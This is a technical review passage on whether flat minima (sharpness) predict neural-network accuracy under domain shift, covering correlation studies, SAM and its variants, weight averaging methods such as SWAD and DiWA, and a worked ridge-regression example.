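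Pooling groups of networks can reverse a trend that holds within each group, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 20%, 21% and 22%, and three trained with augmentation have sharpness 11, 12 and 13 and errors of 10%, 11% and 12%. Within each group the sharper network always has the higher error, so $\tau$ is 1. The pooled set has 15 pairs. The sharper network has the higher error in the 6 pairs within a group and the lower error in the other 9, so $\tau$ is $-0.2$. Both values are correct, but the within-group value is relevant to choosing among runs of one recipe, and the pooled value to choosing which recipe to use.

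The vision transformers did not show the positive trend even within groups. Across the 48 combinations of measure and radius, 47 of the correlations with error on corrupted images were negative, and the lowest was $-0.63$. For the ResNets, the correlations ranged from $-0.62$ to 0.24. Oddly, the only consistent measures for ResNets were the old ones that change under rescaling. All 16 of their correlations on corrupted images were positive, but they were weak, between 0.04 and 0.24. Removing the dependence on scale evidently does not ensure that a measure predicts error better.

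### Regularized networks that are sharper and more robust

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis changed one part of the training recipe at a time. For each of ten random seeds, they trained networks from the same initial weights and with the same data order, adding augmentation, weight decay or SAM. One of their measures was relative flatness, which Zou and colleagues also used. These are the average results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with training accuracy calculated from the reported test accuracy and generalization gap.

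| Training | Relative flatness (low = flat) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35 | 100% | 72.0% | 58.6% |
| Weight decay | 60 | 100% | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| SAM | 75 | 100% | 79.4% | 66.3% |
| Weight decay and SAM | 89 | 100% | 80.2% | 67.1% |
| Augmentation | 2,903 | 99.0% | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| Augmentation and SAM | 4,971 | 97.7% | 90.8% | 71.4% |

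Across these six averages, sharper networks are almost always more robust, with $\tau$ of about $-0.87$ between relative flatness (higher values mean sharper) and error on corrupted images. Augmentation and SAM follow a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, but weight decay alone raised relative flatness there from 32 to 137 while accuracy on corrupted images fell from 38.8% to 37.9%. In another exception, SAM alone made the TinyImageNet networks slightly flatter by both measures that could be computed, and raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%.

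More sharpness is not always better, either. When Mason-Williams and colleagues increased the radius of SAM to 0.25, relative flatness (higher means sharper) rose to 4,876 and accuracy on corrupted images rose to 68.5%. At a radius of 0.5, relative flatness was still 4,156, but accuracy on corrupted images dropped to 52.8%. Those networks got only about 64% of the training images right, so they had failed to learn the task. A radius of 0.0025 gave networks that were flatter than the baseline and slightly more robust.

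On one interpretation, sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is. In an experiment supporting this view, a small network had to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. Networks were sharper when the circles were closer together, but all of them classified every test point correctly. A sharpness value therefore means little unless it is compared with others from the same task.

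Differences in the networks' confidence probably explain much of the table. Under cross-entropy, curvature is close to zero when a network is very confident and correct. The baseline networks ended with a training loss of about 0.0001, or a probability of about 0.9999 for the correct class. For logistic loss, the curvature of an example with predicted probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so going from 0.9999 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 100. Sharpness in the table rises 84-fold, from 35 to 2,903. Augmentation keeps a network from becoming so confident on the original images because the network must also fit altered copies of them. Augmentation improves accuracy for other reasons, so the higher sharpness may be a by-product.

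### Why the correlations change sign

Learning rate is the best-documented common cause of sharpness and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that higher learning rates gave lower adaptive sharpness, especially among networks with the same augmentation. When a ResNet is trained from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalization too, so flatter networks tend to generalize better. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate moves the network further from its pretrained features. CLIP's pretrained features are more robust to domain shift than any it can learn from ImageNet alone, so models fine-tuned with high learning rates end up flatter but less accurate on sketches. The correlation between sharpness and accuracy therefore has opposite signs in the two settings, even though learning rate affects sharpness the same way in both. Batch size and momentum can have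 similar effects because they also change the amount of noise in training. A study that varies all three may therefore mostly repeat one comparison, even if it appears to provide broad evidence.

The size of the weights also affects both measured sharpness and accuracy on new domains. Weight decay keeps weights small and so lowers the model's confidence, which can raise the sharpness measured on its raw outputs. Among the 56 transformers trained from scratch, those with more weight decay fairly consistently had lower error on the shifted test sets when models with and without dropout were compared separately. This would help explain why the raw sharpness measures correlate negatively with error in these models, and why normalizing the outputs removes or reverses the correlation.

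The size of the weights also affects a regression test by Zou and colleagues that seems to favour flatness. They fitted ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to 50 examples, then rotated the true weight vector to simulate domain shift. Increasing the penalty lowered both the sharpness and the loss under shift, until the model began to underfit. But at a rotation of 180°, every correct output changes sign. If the true weights have length 1, a model that was perfect on the source now has an average squared error of 4, while a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 and a relative flatness of zero, the lowest possible value. Part of the flat models' advantage in this test therefore comes from predicting smaller numbers, which helps against this kind of shift whether or not the model has learned anything.

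The correlation also depends on how varied the models are. Zou and colleagues mostly compared runs of one method, and the positive trend among CIFAR-10 ResNets also appeared within groups. The negative results often come from comparing models with different training recipes or data. When Andriushchenko and colleagues combined the transformers with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining, the pretrained models generalized better and had much higher worst-case sharpness. Fan and colleagues, whose sharper networks had trained on more data, similarly note that the older literature compared minima that different optimizers reached on the same data. Still, comparing similar models doesn't guarantee a positive correlation, as the BERT models show.

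Even without confounding, the best sharpness measure depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with diagonal linear networks, where each input has a single effective coefficient $\beta_i$, the product of two weights. For suitably scaled perturbations and standardized, uncorrelated inputs, average-case sharpness at a minimum is $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness is $\max_i|\beta_i|$. Both equal 1 for the coefficients $(1,0,0,0)$, but for $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ average-case sharpness is 2 and worst-case sharpness is 0.5. A small sum is the better sign of low test loss when only a few inputs matter, and a small maximum is better when all of them matter a little. In a test with 200 networks and a target with 90% of its coefficients equal to zero, average-case sharpness, the appropriate measure, reached a $\tau$ of about 0.8 with test loss. Nobody knows which measure suits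 a vision transformer on photographs, and a domain shift could change the answer.

### Measurements on pretrained models since 2025

CLIP and BERT are old, and newer measurements under domain shift are scarce. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the most positive ones in *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection*. They trained 24 systems to distinguish real from synthetic speech, using about 25,000 clean English recordings. Most of the systems were fine-tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0 or XLS-R, which are pretrained on large amounts of speech. Across six test sets with new attacks, languages or recording conditions, $\tau$ between worst-case sharpness and error ranged from 0.32 to 0.72. It was highest for deepfakes and real speech collected in uncontrolled conditions.

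However, Huang and colleagues measured sharpness on the labelled test data rather than the training data, and anyone who has those labels can compute the error directly. Sharpness and error are also related almost by definition. The trained weights are not at a minimum of the test loss, so the worst rise in loss within a small radius depends largely on the slope of the loss, which is steep for misclassified examples. In two of the systems, sharpness increased when the test data contained more kinds of attack or a new language, but hardly changed with the number of speakers. Sharpness measured this way is therefore a reasonable description of how a shift affects a model, but it does not predict the effect in advance.

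The pool also mixes architectures. One system, trained from scratch, had an error of 34% on the uncontrolled recordings, while a fine-tuned XLS-R had 6%. In Huang and colleagues' plots, a pretrained wav2vec model was consistently less sharp than the system trained from scratch. Pretraining may therefore have lowered both sharpness and error, whereas in the ImageNet-21k transformers it was associated with higher sharpness.

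Two other recent papers tested sharpness measures without domain shift. *Rényi Sharpness* reports that its measure correlates strongly with generalization. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) reports that its measure correlates more strongly with the generalization gap than existing measures do, across 1,152 models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But a small gap between training and test accuracy does not mean high accuracy. In the SAM experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues, the networks with a radius of 0.5 had the smallest gap, 1.6 percentage points, but also the lowest test accuracy, 62.9%.

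There is even less evidence for large language models. Engineers often adapt them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. According to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had barely discussed how sharpness relates to generalization for LoRA, partly because they lacked efficient tools to measure it.

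## Training methods that seek flat minima, tested on new domains

If flatness causes better accuracy on new domains, then training a network to be flatter should improve that accuracy. Training methods that seek flat minima can test this prediction, which correlations among trained networks cannot. The best known are SAM, which changes the gradient used in each update, and weight averaging, which leaves the updates unchanged and keeps an average of the weights.

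### The SAM update

SAM, which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, minimizes the highest training loss within a radius $\rho$ of the current weights. Finding that highest point exactly would take too long. Over a short distance, though, the loss is nearly linear, so the worst direction is roughly that of the gradient. Each update then has two steps:

$$\Delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)}{\|\nabla\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)\|},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta+\Delta^*).$$

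The first step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill. The second computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights with step size $\eta$. Schapiro and Zhao explain that the exact derivative has another term, because $\Delta^*$ depends on $\theta$, and that SAM drops this term. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, so training takes about twice as long.

The earlier one-weight example shows why this favours flat minima. Take the curves $\tfrac12cw^2$ with $c=1$ and $c=100$, a step size of 0.01 and a radius of 0.05. On the sharp curve, ordinary gradient descent reaches the minimum in a single step. SAM, however, ends up alternating between $0.05$ and $-0.05$, where the loss is 0.125. From $w=0.05$, it computes the gradient at 0.10, which is 10, and moves to $-0.05$, and the next update takes it back. On the flat curve, SAM ends up alternating between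 points only about 0.00025 on either side of the minimum, where the loss is practically zero. In a network with millions of weights, this instability can push training out of a sharp region and into a flatter one.

### SWAD: averaging the weights of one run

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), the method of Izmailov and colleagues, saves a model's weights every few epochs late in training and averages the saved sets, usually fewer than ten. Cha and colleagues saw two problems with using SWA on DomainBed. Training is short, less than two epochs on the largest dataset, so there are few sets to average. Models also overfit the smaller datasets within a few epochs, so the late weights are poor.

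Their method, SWAD, averages the weights after every iteration, but only between a start $t_s$ and an end $t_e$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{SWAD}}=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t.$$

The start and end of averaging both depend on the validation loss, measured on held-out source images. Averaging starts at the first point whose validation loss is lower than the next two values. It ends at the first of six consecutive points whose losses all exceed the loss at the start by more than 30% (20% on VLCS). For example, if the loss at the start is 0.20, all six values must be above 0.26.

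The choice of which window of iterations to average over matters a lot. On PACS and VLCS, SWA with a fixed window had an average target accuracy of 81.6%, and averaging every iteration in that window gave 81.7%. Choosing the window by validation loss gave 82.2% when averaging every 100 iterations and 83.0% when averaging every iteration. Dense averaging therefore added only 0.1 points with the fixed window, compared with 0.8 points when the window excluded overfitted weights.

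The main test used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and five DomainBed datasets: PACS, VLCS, DomainNet, OfficeHome (65 kinds of everyday object in four styles) and TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations). Each number is the average accuracy over all choices of target domain.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
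| ERM, published | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| ERM, rerun | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SAM and SWAD | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

SWAD averaged 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for the published ERM runs and 64.5% for CORAL, the best single earlier method, which aligns the feature statistics of the domains. Taking the best earlier score on each dataset gives an average of 65.3%. Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on DomainNet as the published ERM runs did, which by itself raised ERM's accuracy there by 3.1 points. SWAD's average gain is 2.7 points over their own rerun of ERM, compared with 3.6 over the published runs.

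### Did flatness produce the gain?

Cha and colleagues measured flatness on PACS as the average rise in loss at a given distance from the trained weights. SWAD had the smallest rise for every target style, on both the source domains and the target domain. SAM and SWA found flatter minima than ERM on average. In plots of the loss surface, three checkpoints from an ordinary run lay at the edge of a low-loss region and the average of their weights lay near its centre, even for the loss on the target domain.

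"SWAD: Domain Generalization by Seeking Flat Minima" compares SWAD with methods that help on the source domains, to show that SWAD does more than improve accuracy in general. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy on new source images from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered target accuracy from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD raised both, to 97.7% and 87.1%. This is good evidence that higher source accuracy does not fully explain SWAD's gain on the target. It is weaker evidence that flatness explains the gain, because SAM, which also finds flat minima, reached 97.4% on the source but only 85.5% on the target, an improvement well within the variation between runs.

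*Seeking Consistent Flat Minima for Better Domain Generalization via Refining Loss Landscapes* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which SAM tended to reach wider basins, while SWA only located the centre of a basin. Averaging weights, as SWA does, can lower the loss without finding a flatter minimum. In the one-weight example, weights that jump between $-0.05$ and $0.05$ average to zero, which is the bottom of the sharp curve, where the curvature is still 100.

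Ramé and colleagues tested the flatness explanation by comparing SAM with weight averaging. They trained on three of OfficeHome's styles (clip art, product pictures and photographs) and tested on the fourth, art. They averaged weights with MA (moving average), an earlier method by Devansh Arpit and colleagues that takes the mean of all weights from the hundredth batch onwards. SAM's Hessian trace was about as low as MA's on both the source and target domains, but MA was more accurate on the target. Combining the two methods gave flatter minima than either alone but was no more accurate than MA.

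The same pattern appeared with averages of separate training runs. On art, a single SAM run scored higher than a single ERM run (63.5% against 62.9%), but averaging the weights of 20 runs raised ERM to 67.3% and SAM only to 66.7%.

This experiment covers one target domain, and the Hessian trace can change when the weights are rescaled, so "similar flatness" is only approximate. But the results of Cha and colleagues on five datasets agree with it. Adding SAM to SWAD lowered the average from 66.9% to 65.5%. They did not tune SAM for the combination, which may explain part of the drop, but they did not tune CORAL either, and CORAL with SWAD reached 67.3%. A low Hessian trace is evidently not enough to get the benefit of averaging.

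### Diversity among the averaged models

Ramé and colleagues derive their alternative explanation from their decomposition of target error. Averaging models reduces the variance but not the covariance, so it helps most when the models make different mistakes. They measured the diversity of a pair of models by dividing the number of images that exactly one model gets wrong by the number that both get wrong. If exactly one model is wrong on 12% of sketches and both are wrong on 20%, the diversity is 0.6.

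On OfficeHome, the average of several models improved more on a typical individual model when the models were more diverse, and this relation was steeper when more models were averaged. Models from separate runs were more diverse than checkpoints from one run, and their average gradually came to perform better than the average of those checkpoints as the number of averaged models grew to 60. Checkpoints from a SAM run were much less diverse than checkpoints from an ERM run, which would explain why SAM adds nothing to averaging.

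Ensembles provide the clearest argument against flatness as the main cause. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks without changing their weights, so it has no single position in weight space that could be flat. On DomainBed, an ensemble of 20 ERM models averaged 67.1%, compared with 66.8% for a single model with the mean of their weights and 64.6% for ERM alone. Averaging predictions therefore achieves most of the gain from averaging weights without moving to a flatter point.

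Weight averaging is still more practical than ensembling, because an ensemble of 20 networks takes 20 times as long as a single network to classify an image. DiWA, the method of Ramé and colleagues, averages the weights from training runs that an engineer would need for a hyperparameter search anyway. The runs must start from the same pretrained weights and use moderate hyperparameters, or the averaged network can perform worse than the individual networks.

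Flatness and diversity are not entirely separate explanations. Suppose the weights from different runs have covariance matrix $C$ and lie close together, so that predictions change almost linearly between them. For squared error, the average variance on the target is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_T}[\mathrm{var}(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(CH_T),$$

where $H_T$ is the Hessian of the target risk, without the terms that come from second derivatives of the network's output. The variance is large when runs differ along directions of high target curvature. An engineer could reduce it by lowering that curvature or by averaging out the differences between runs. If SAM does some of the former, less variance remains for averaging to remove. The OfficeHome numbers fit this: averaging 20 runs adds 4.4 points to ERM but only 3.2 to SAM.

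### Eight variants of SAM

Schapiro and Zhao compared SAM and seven of its variants with Adam, a standard optimizer, on four smaller problems. In the first, a model trains on handwritten digits and is tested on digits with every pixel value raised by 1. In the second, the test digits are rotated by 60 degrees instead. In the third, a model predicts forest type from map data, with the source and target at opposite extremes of distance from water. In the fourth, a model classifies school portraits by gender, training on the oldest portraits and testing on the newest.

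The paper reports that SAM beats Adam by 4.76% on average, and that the strongest SAM variants beat Adam by 8.01%. These are relative improvements, equal to 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points. The larger figure uses the best variant for each dataset, but this choice adds little, since FriendlySAM alone gains 5.1 points. The table gives target accuracy in percent for some optimizers.

| Optimizer | Rotated digits | Shifted pixel values | Forest type | Portraits |
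|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 25.3 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 4.9 | 69.8 ± 2.3 | 86.4 ± 1.3 |
| SAM | 26.1 ± 0.9 | 93.9 ± 1.5 | 72.3 ± 1.1 | 87.8 ± 0.8 |
| FisherSAM | 27.2 ± 1.5 | 96.5 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 3.3 | 88.7 ± 0.7 |
| FriendlySAM | 26.8 ± 0.7 | 95.6 ± 1.0 | 73.6 ± 0.1 | 90.8 ± 1.4 |
| NoSAM | 24.8 ± 2.4 | 95.3 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.4 | 87.7 ± 0.7 |

About two thirds of SAM's average gain comes from the dataset with shifted pixel values. On the other three datasets, the gain averages 1.6 points, which is similar to the variation between runs. Every optimizer misclassified about three quarters of the rotated digits. The stated learning rates also differ, at 0.01 for SAM and 0.001 for Adam, so some of the difference in results may be unrelated to sharpness.

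FisherSAM uses the Fisher information to scale the uphill step, and FriendlySAM removes the part of that step that points along the gradient of the whole training set. NoSAM perturbs only the network's normalization layers, which contain a small share of the weights, yet on average it matches SAM. This suggests that SAM does not work by making the loss flat in all directions, since perturbing so few weights should then give worse results.

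### Penalizing slopes as well as heights

SAM considers only how high the loss rises within the radius. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization*, add a penalty on the steepest slope there. Their method, FAD, minimizes the training loss plus $\beta$ times

$$\alpha\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\big[\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta+\Delta)-\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\rho\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\big\|\nabla\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta+\Delta)\big\|.$$

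At a minimum where the loss is locally quadratic, the height term is $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$ and the slope term is $\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, so the two penalties differ only by a factor of two. This relationship breaks down away from a minimum or when the radius covers several dips. With several dips, the loss can be low at most points within the radius even though the slopes between the dips are steep.

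To avoid computing second derivatives, FAD uses four ordinary gradients. The first, $g_0$, is at the current weights and $g_1$ is at SAM's uphill point. FAD then moves a distance $\rho$ from the current weights in the direction $g_1-g_0$ and computes $g_2$, and a further $\rho$ uphill from there it computes $g_3$. The update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(g_0+\beta[\alpha(g_1-g_0)+(1-\alpha)(g_3-g_2)]\big).$$

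With $\alpha=\beta=1$ this reduces to SAM. A bound accompanies the method, but its shift term is again a constant that the optimizer cannot change.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine optimizers on the five DomainBed datasets and NICO++. Adam averaged 65.6% accuracy, SAM 66.4% and FAD 67.6%. AdaHessian, which they do not classify as a flatness-seeking optimizer, reached 66.3%, almost the same as SAM. FAD's advantage was largest on PACS (88.2 ± 0.5%, against 85.3 ± 1.0% for SAM), while on TerraIncognita both averaged 45.7%.

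FAD takes about three times as long per iteration as Adam, so a fair comparison gives Adam more iterations. On the four datasets for which Zhang and colleagues report timings, Adam reached 77.3% after 15,000 iterations (about 4,500 seconds), and FAD reached 78.7% after 5,000 iterations (about 5,100 seconds). Extra computing time therefore does not account for most of the gain.

The curvature measurements fit poorly with the idea that flatness alone explains the accuracy gains. With sketches as the target domain, the Hessian trace was 1,382 for Adam, 7.6 for SAM and 4.6 for FAD. SAM cut the trace by a factor of about 180, and its accuracy on PACS was 1.1 points above Adam's. FAD cut the trace by a further factor of 1.6 and gained another 2.9 points. Either the second, much smaller reduction in curvature mattered more than the first, or FAD helps in some other way.

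### Sharpness in several source domains

With several source domains, SAM usually computes one uphill step from their combined loss. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*, point out that the domain with the largest gradient, which tends to be the one the network has learned least well, dominates this step. SAM's sharpness estimate then reflects that domain more than the others. On TerraIncognita, they found SAM less accurate than ERM at every radius they tried.

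Their method, DISAM, subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the domains' losses from the function that the uphill step climbs. If $M$ is the number of source domains and $a_i$ is domain $i$'s share of the training data, its gradient gets the weight

$$a_i-\frac{2\lambda}{M}\Big(\mathcal{L}_i-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}_j\Big).$$

Domains with an above-average loss therefore have less influence on the perturbation. Suppose three equally large domains have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. With the default $\lambda=0.1$, their weights change from one third each to about 0.353, 0.347 and 0.300. This mild correction applies only to the uphill step, so the update itself still reduces the ordinary combined loss. DISAM takes hardly more computation than SAM and works with a larger radius, up to 0.2 instead of 0.09 on PACS.

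SAM's effect on TerraIncognita varies between experiments. It scored below ERM in the results of Cha and colleagues, but 1.3 points above Adam in the FAD experiments. In published results that use CLIP as the starting network, SAM and ERM are within 0.1 points of each other on that dataset. In the same results, DISAM averages 76.5% on DomainBed and SAM averages 76.2%, so DISAM's overall benefit over SAM is small.

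Balancing the perturbation does not ensure that a minimum in one domain is also a minimum in another. Photographs and cartoons could each have a wide basin, but in different places. Li and colleagues' self-feedback training tries to bring the basins together by changing the loss. It alternates between two phases. The feedback phase holds out some of the source domains and measures how much their loss landscape differs from that of the domains used for training. In the refinement phase, a second model replaces the fixed labels with soft ones, such as 90% horse and 10% dog, and adjusts them to reduce this difference.

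Averaged over five datasets, this method beat SAM by 2.6% with a ResNet-50 and by 1.5% with a vision transformer. It is sensible to use the held-out domain as a stand-in for the unknown target, but consistency between photographs and cartoons may not extend to sketches. Li and colleagues note that soft labels also make a network less overconfident, which could improve accuracy whether or not the basins align.

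### Flatness and agreement between domain gradients

Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, put the disagreement between domains into a formula. They treat the $K$ source domains as random draws from a distribution over domains. Let $\theta^\star$ be the weights with the lowest risk $R$ averaged over that whole distribution, $\bar H$ the Hessian of $R$ there, and $\Sigma_g$ the covariance of the domains' gradients there. Training finds the minimum $\hat\theta$ for the $K$ source domains, and Gaussian noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$ then perturbs the weights. The expected excess risk is

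$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat\theta+\xi)\big]-R(\theta^\star)\approx\frac{1}{2K}\mathrm{tr}\big(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\bar H).$$

The first term arises because training uses only $K$ domains. At $\theta^\star$ the gradients of all possible domains average to zero, but those of the $K$ source domains average to some $\hat g$, which has covariance $\Sigma_g/K$. Training therefore ends at about $\theta^\star-\bar H^{-1}\hat g$, and substituting this displacement into the quadratic approximation of $R$ gives the first term. The second term is the average rise in loss under random noise, as in a PAC-Bayes bound.

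Even in a model with one weight, either term can be small while the other is large. If the gradients have variance 1, a curvature of 0.01 gives $\mathrm{tr}(\bar H) = 0.01$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g) = 100$. With a curvature of 100, the two values swap. Ballas and Diou conclude that reducing one term by changing the curvature always increases the other.

That conclusion holds only if $\Sigma_g$ stays fixed when the curvature changes. Suppose instead that the domains' loss curves are copies of one curve of curvature $c$, moved sideways by random distances with variance $v$. Their gradients at $\theta^\star$ then have variance $c^2v$, and the first term becomes $cv/(2K)$. Both terms now fall as the curve becomes flatter, which is the usual argument for flat minima. Here is the total for three source domains and $\sigma=0.1$, with a variance of 0.03 in the gradients or in the sideways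 moves:

| Curvature | Gradient differences fixed | Sideways moves fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Whether a minimum can be too flat thus depends on how the domains differ. The curvature term exists only because the theorem adds noise to the weights, and $\sigma=0$ when the trained weights are used unchanged. The formula also omits terms of order $K^{-3/2}$, which may not be small with three source domains. It requires positive curvature in every direction, which ReLU networks lack.

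The training method in the paper, SAGE, changes both of SAM's steps. SAM's uphill step moves each layer mostly along the directions in which its gradient is largest, while SAGE's moves it equally far along all the directions that the gradient contains, in proportion to the size of the layer's weights. SAGE then adds random noise to the update, with more noise when the gradients of the source domains point in different directions and none when they all point the same way.

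With a CLIP vision transformer, SAGE averages 78.9% on DomainBed, compared with 75.5% for ERM and 76.2% for SAM. The next best method is BOA, at 78.1%, which searches along low-loss paths between minima. Most of SAGE's lead over BOA comes from DomainNet, and on the other four datasets the two differ by 0.2 points on average. Ballas and Diou took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper and give no variation between runs in this comparison, so the 0.8-point lead is hard to judge.

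Ballas and Diou tested the separate components of SAGE on OfficeHome, where the full method scores 87.1%. Without the noise it scores 86.8%, and with SAM's usual direction for the uphill step it scores 86.3%. A loss of 0.3 points is weak evidence that gradient agreement is necessary. Ballas and Diou acknowledge that the theorem only motivates the method and that they have not shown that either component reduces the corresponding term.

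### Gains compared with seeds, tuning and pretraining

ERM's average varies between these experiments, so a method's score is informative only when compared with ERM's score from the same experiment. All the averages below cover the same five DomainBed datasets.

| Experiment | Method | ERM | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues, ResNet-50 | SAM | 64.2 | 64.5 | 0.3 |
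| | SWAD | 64.2 | 66.9 | 2.7 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | SAM | 63.3 | 64.1 | 0.8 |
| | SWAD | 63.3 | 65.3 | 2.0 |
| | FAD | 63.3 | 65.3 | 2.0 |
| | FAD and SWAD | 63.3 | 66.5 | 3.2 |
| Ramé and colleagues, ResNet-50 | MA | 64.6 | 66.6 | 2.0 |
| | DiWA, 60 runs | 64.6 | 67.1 | 2.5 |
| | DiWA, 60 runs, last layer trained first | 65.6 | 68.0 | 2.4 |
| Ballas and Diou, CLIP | SAM | 75.5 | 76.2 | 0.7 |
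| | SAGE | 75.5 | 78.9 | 3.4 |

Weight averaging has the best support, with gains of 2.0 to 2.7 points in three separate experiments, much larger than the random variation. The reported errors for the published ERM scores range from 0.1 points on DomainNet to 1.8 on TerraIncognita, which gives the five-dataset average an error of about 0.4. SWAD's errors are between 0.1 and 0.3 on every dataset, so its results are also more predictable. SAM's gains of 0.3 to 0.8 points are too close to the random variation to be convincing.

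Tuning also does not seem to explain why averaging works. SWAD has three extra settings, which Cha and colleagues chose using validation data, but MA does almost as well without them. Unlike SAM and SWAD, FAD and SWAD together gain more than either alone, though only one group has tested FAD with SWAD.

Yet average accuracy for ERM on a ResNet-50 ranges from 63.3% to 65.6%, depending on the length of training, the hyperparameter search and whether the last layer is trained first. This range is as large as the typical gain from weight averaging. The starting network matters far more, with plain ERM on a CLIP vision transformer scoring 75.5%, 7.5 points above the best ResNet-50 result in the table. However, CLIP has a different architecture, and its training images probably included many drawings and paintings, so some of these target domains are hardly new to it.

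## When a flat minimum helps and when it fails

Making a deep network flatter also changes its other properties, so accuracy on DomainBed cannot isolate the effect of flatness. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, is simple enough that one can calculate both a solution's sharpness and its error under shift. In the test by Zou and colleagues, the correct output for an input $x$ is $y=x^{\top}\theta^*$, where the true weight vector $\theta^*$ has length 1, and each target domain rotates that vector by an angle $\alpha$.

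### Ridge regression worked out in full

With unlimited training data there is no sampling error, and only the effect of the shift remains. If the $d$ inputs are independent with variance 1, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty. The solution is $c\,\theta^*$ with $c=1/(1+\beta)$, so the penalty shrinks the true vector without changing its direction. The curvature, including the penalty's own, is $1+\beta$ in every direction. Relative flatness, the curvature multiplied by the squared size of the weights, is therefore

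$$\kappa=c^2\cdot d(1+\beta)=\frac{d}{1+\beta}.$$

Write $\theta_\alpha$ for the rotated vector. The average squared error on the target is

$$\mathcal{L}_T=\|c\,\theta^*-\theta_\alpha\|^2=c^2-2c\cos\alpha+1=\underbrace{(1-c)^2}_{\text{source risk}}+\underbrace{2c(1-\cos\alpha)}_{\text{domain-shift gap}}.$$

A larger penalty always narrows the domain-shift gap and always raises the source risk. Which effect is larger depends on the angle:

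| Penalty $\beta$ | $\kappa/d$ | No shift | 30° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.44 |
| Very large | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models with penalties 0 and 1 have equal target risk at about 41°, where $\cos\alpha=0.75$. The sharper model is better below that angle and the flatter one above it. The best penalty for a given angle is $1/\cos\alpha-1$, which is 0.15 at 30° and 1 at 60°. From 90° onwards, no penalty gives a lower target risk than predicting zero for every input. To choose the best penalty, an engineer would have to know the angle, and the training data contain no information about it.

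As $\beta$ grows, $\kappa$ tends to zero, but the model loses everything it learned. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, this underfitting began at penalties above 4 and worsened results on both source and target. The robustness constant does not vanish with $\kappa$, because a model that always predicts zero has a loss of $y^2$, which still varies within a cell if the correct output does. In their bound for ridge regression, the second term, besides $\kappa$, has to cover this variation.

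The flatter model's advantage also depends on measuring squared error. If the task is only to predict whether the output is positive, shrinking the weights does not change the sign of any prediction, so every finite penalty gives the same error rate, $\alpha/180°$. At $\alpha = 41°$ that is 23%, however small $\kappa$ is.

Rotating the true vector changes the correct outputs but not the inputs. If the inputs change instead and the rule stays the same, flatness only does harm. The unpenalized model still predicts perfectly because it has learned the rule, while the model with $\beta=1$ has a risk of $0.25v$, where $v$ is the variance of the target inputs along $\theta^*$. If that variance rises from 1 to 4, the risk rises from 0.25 to 1.

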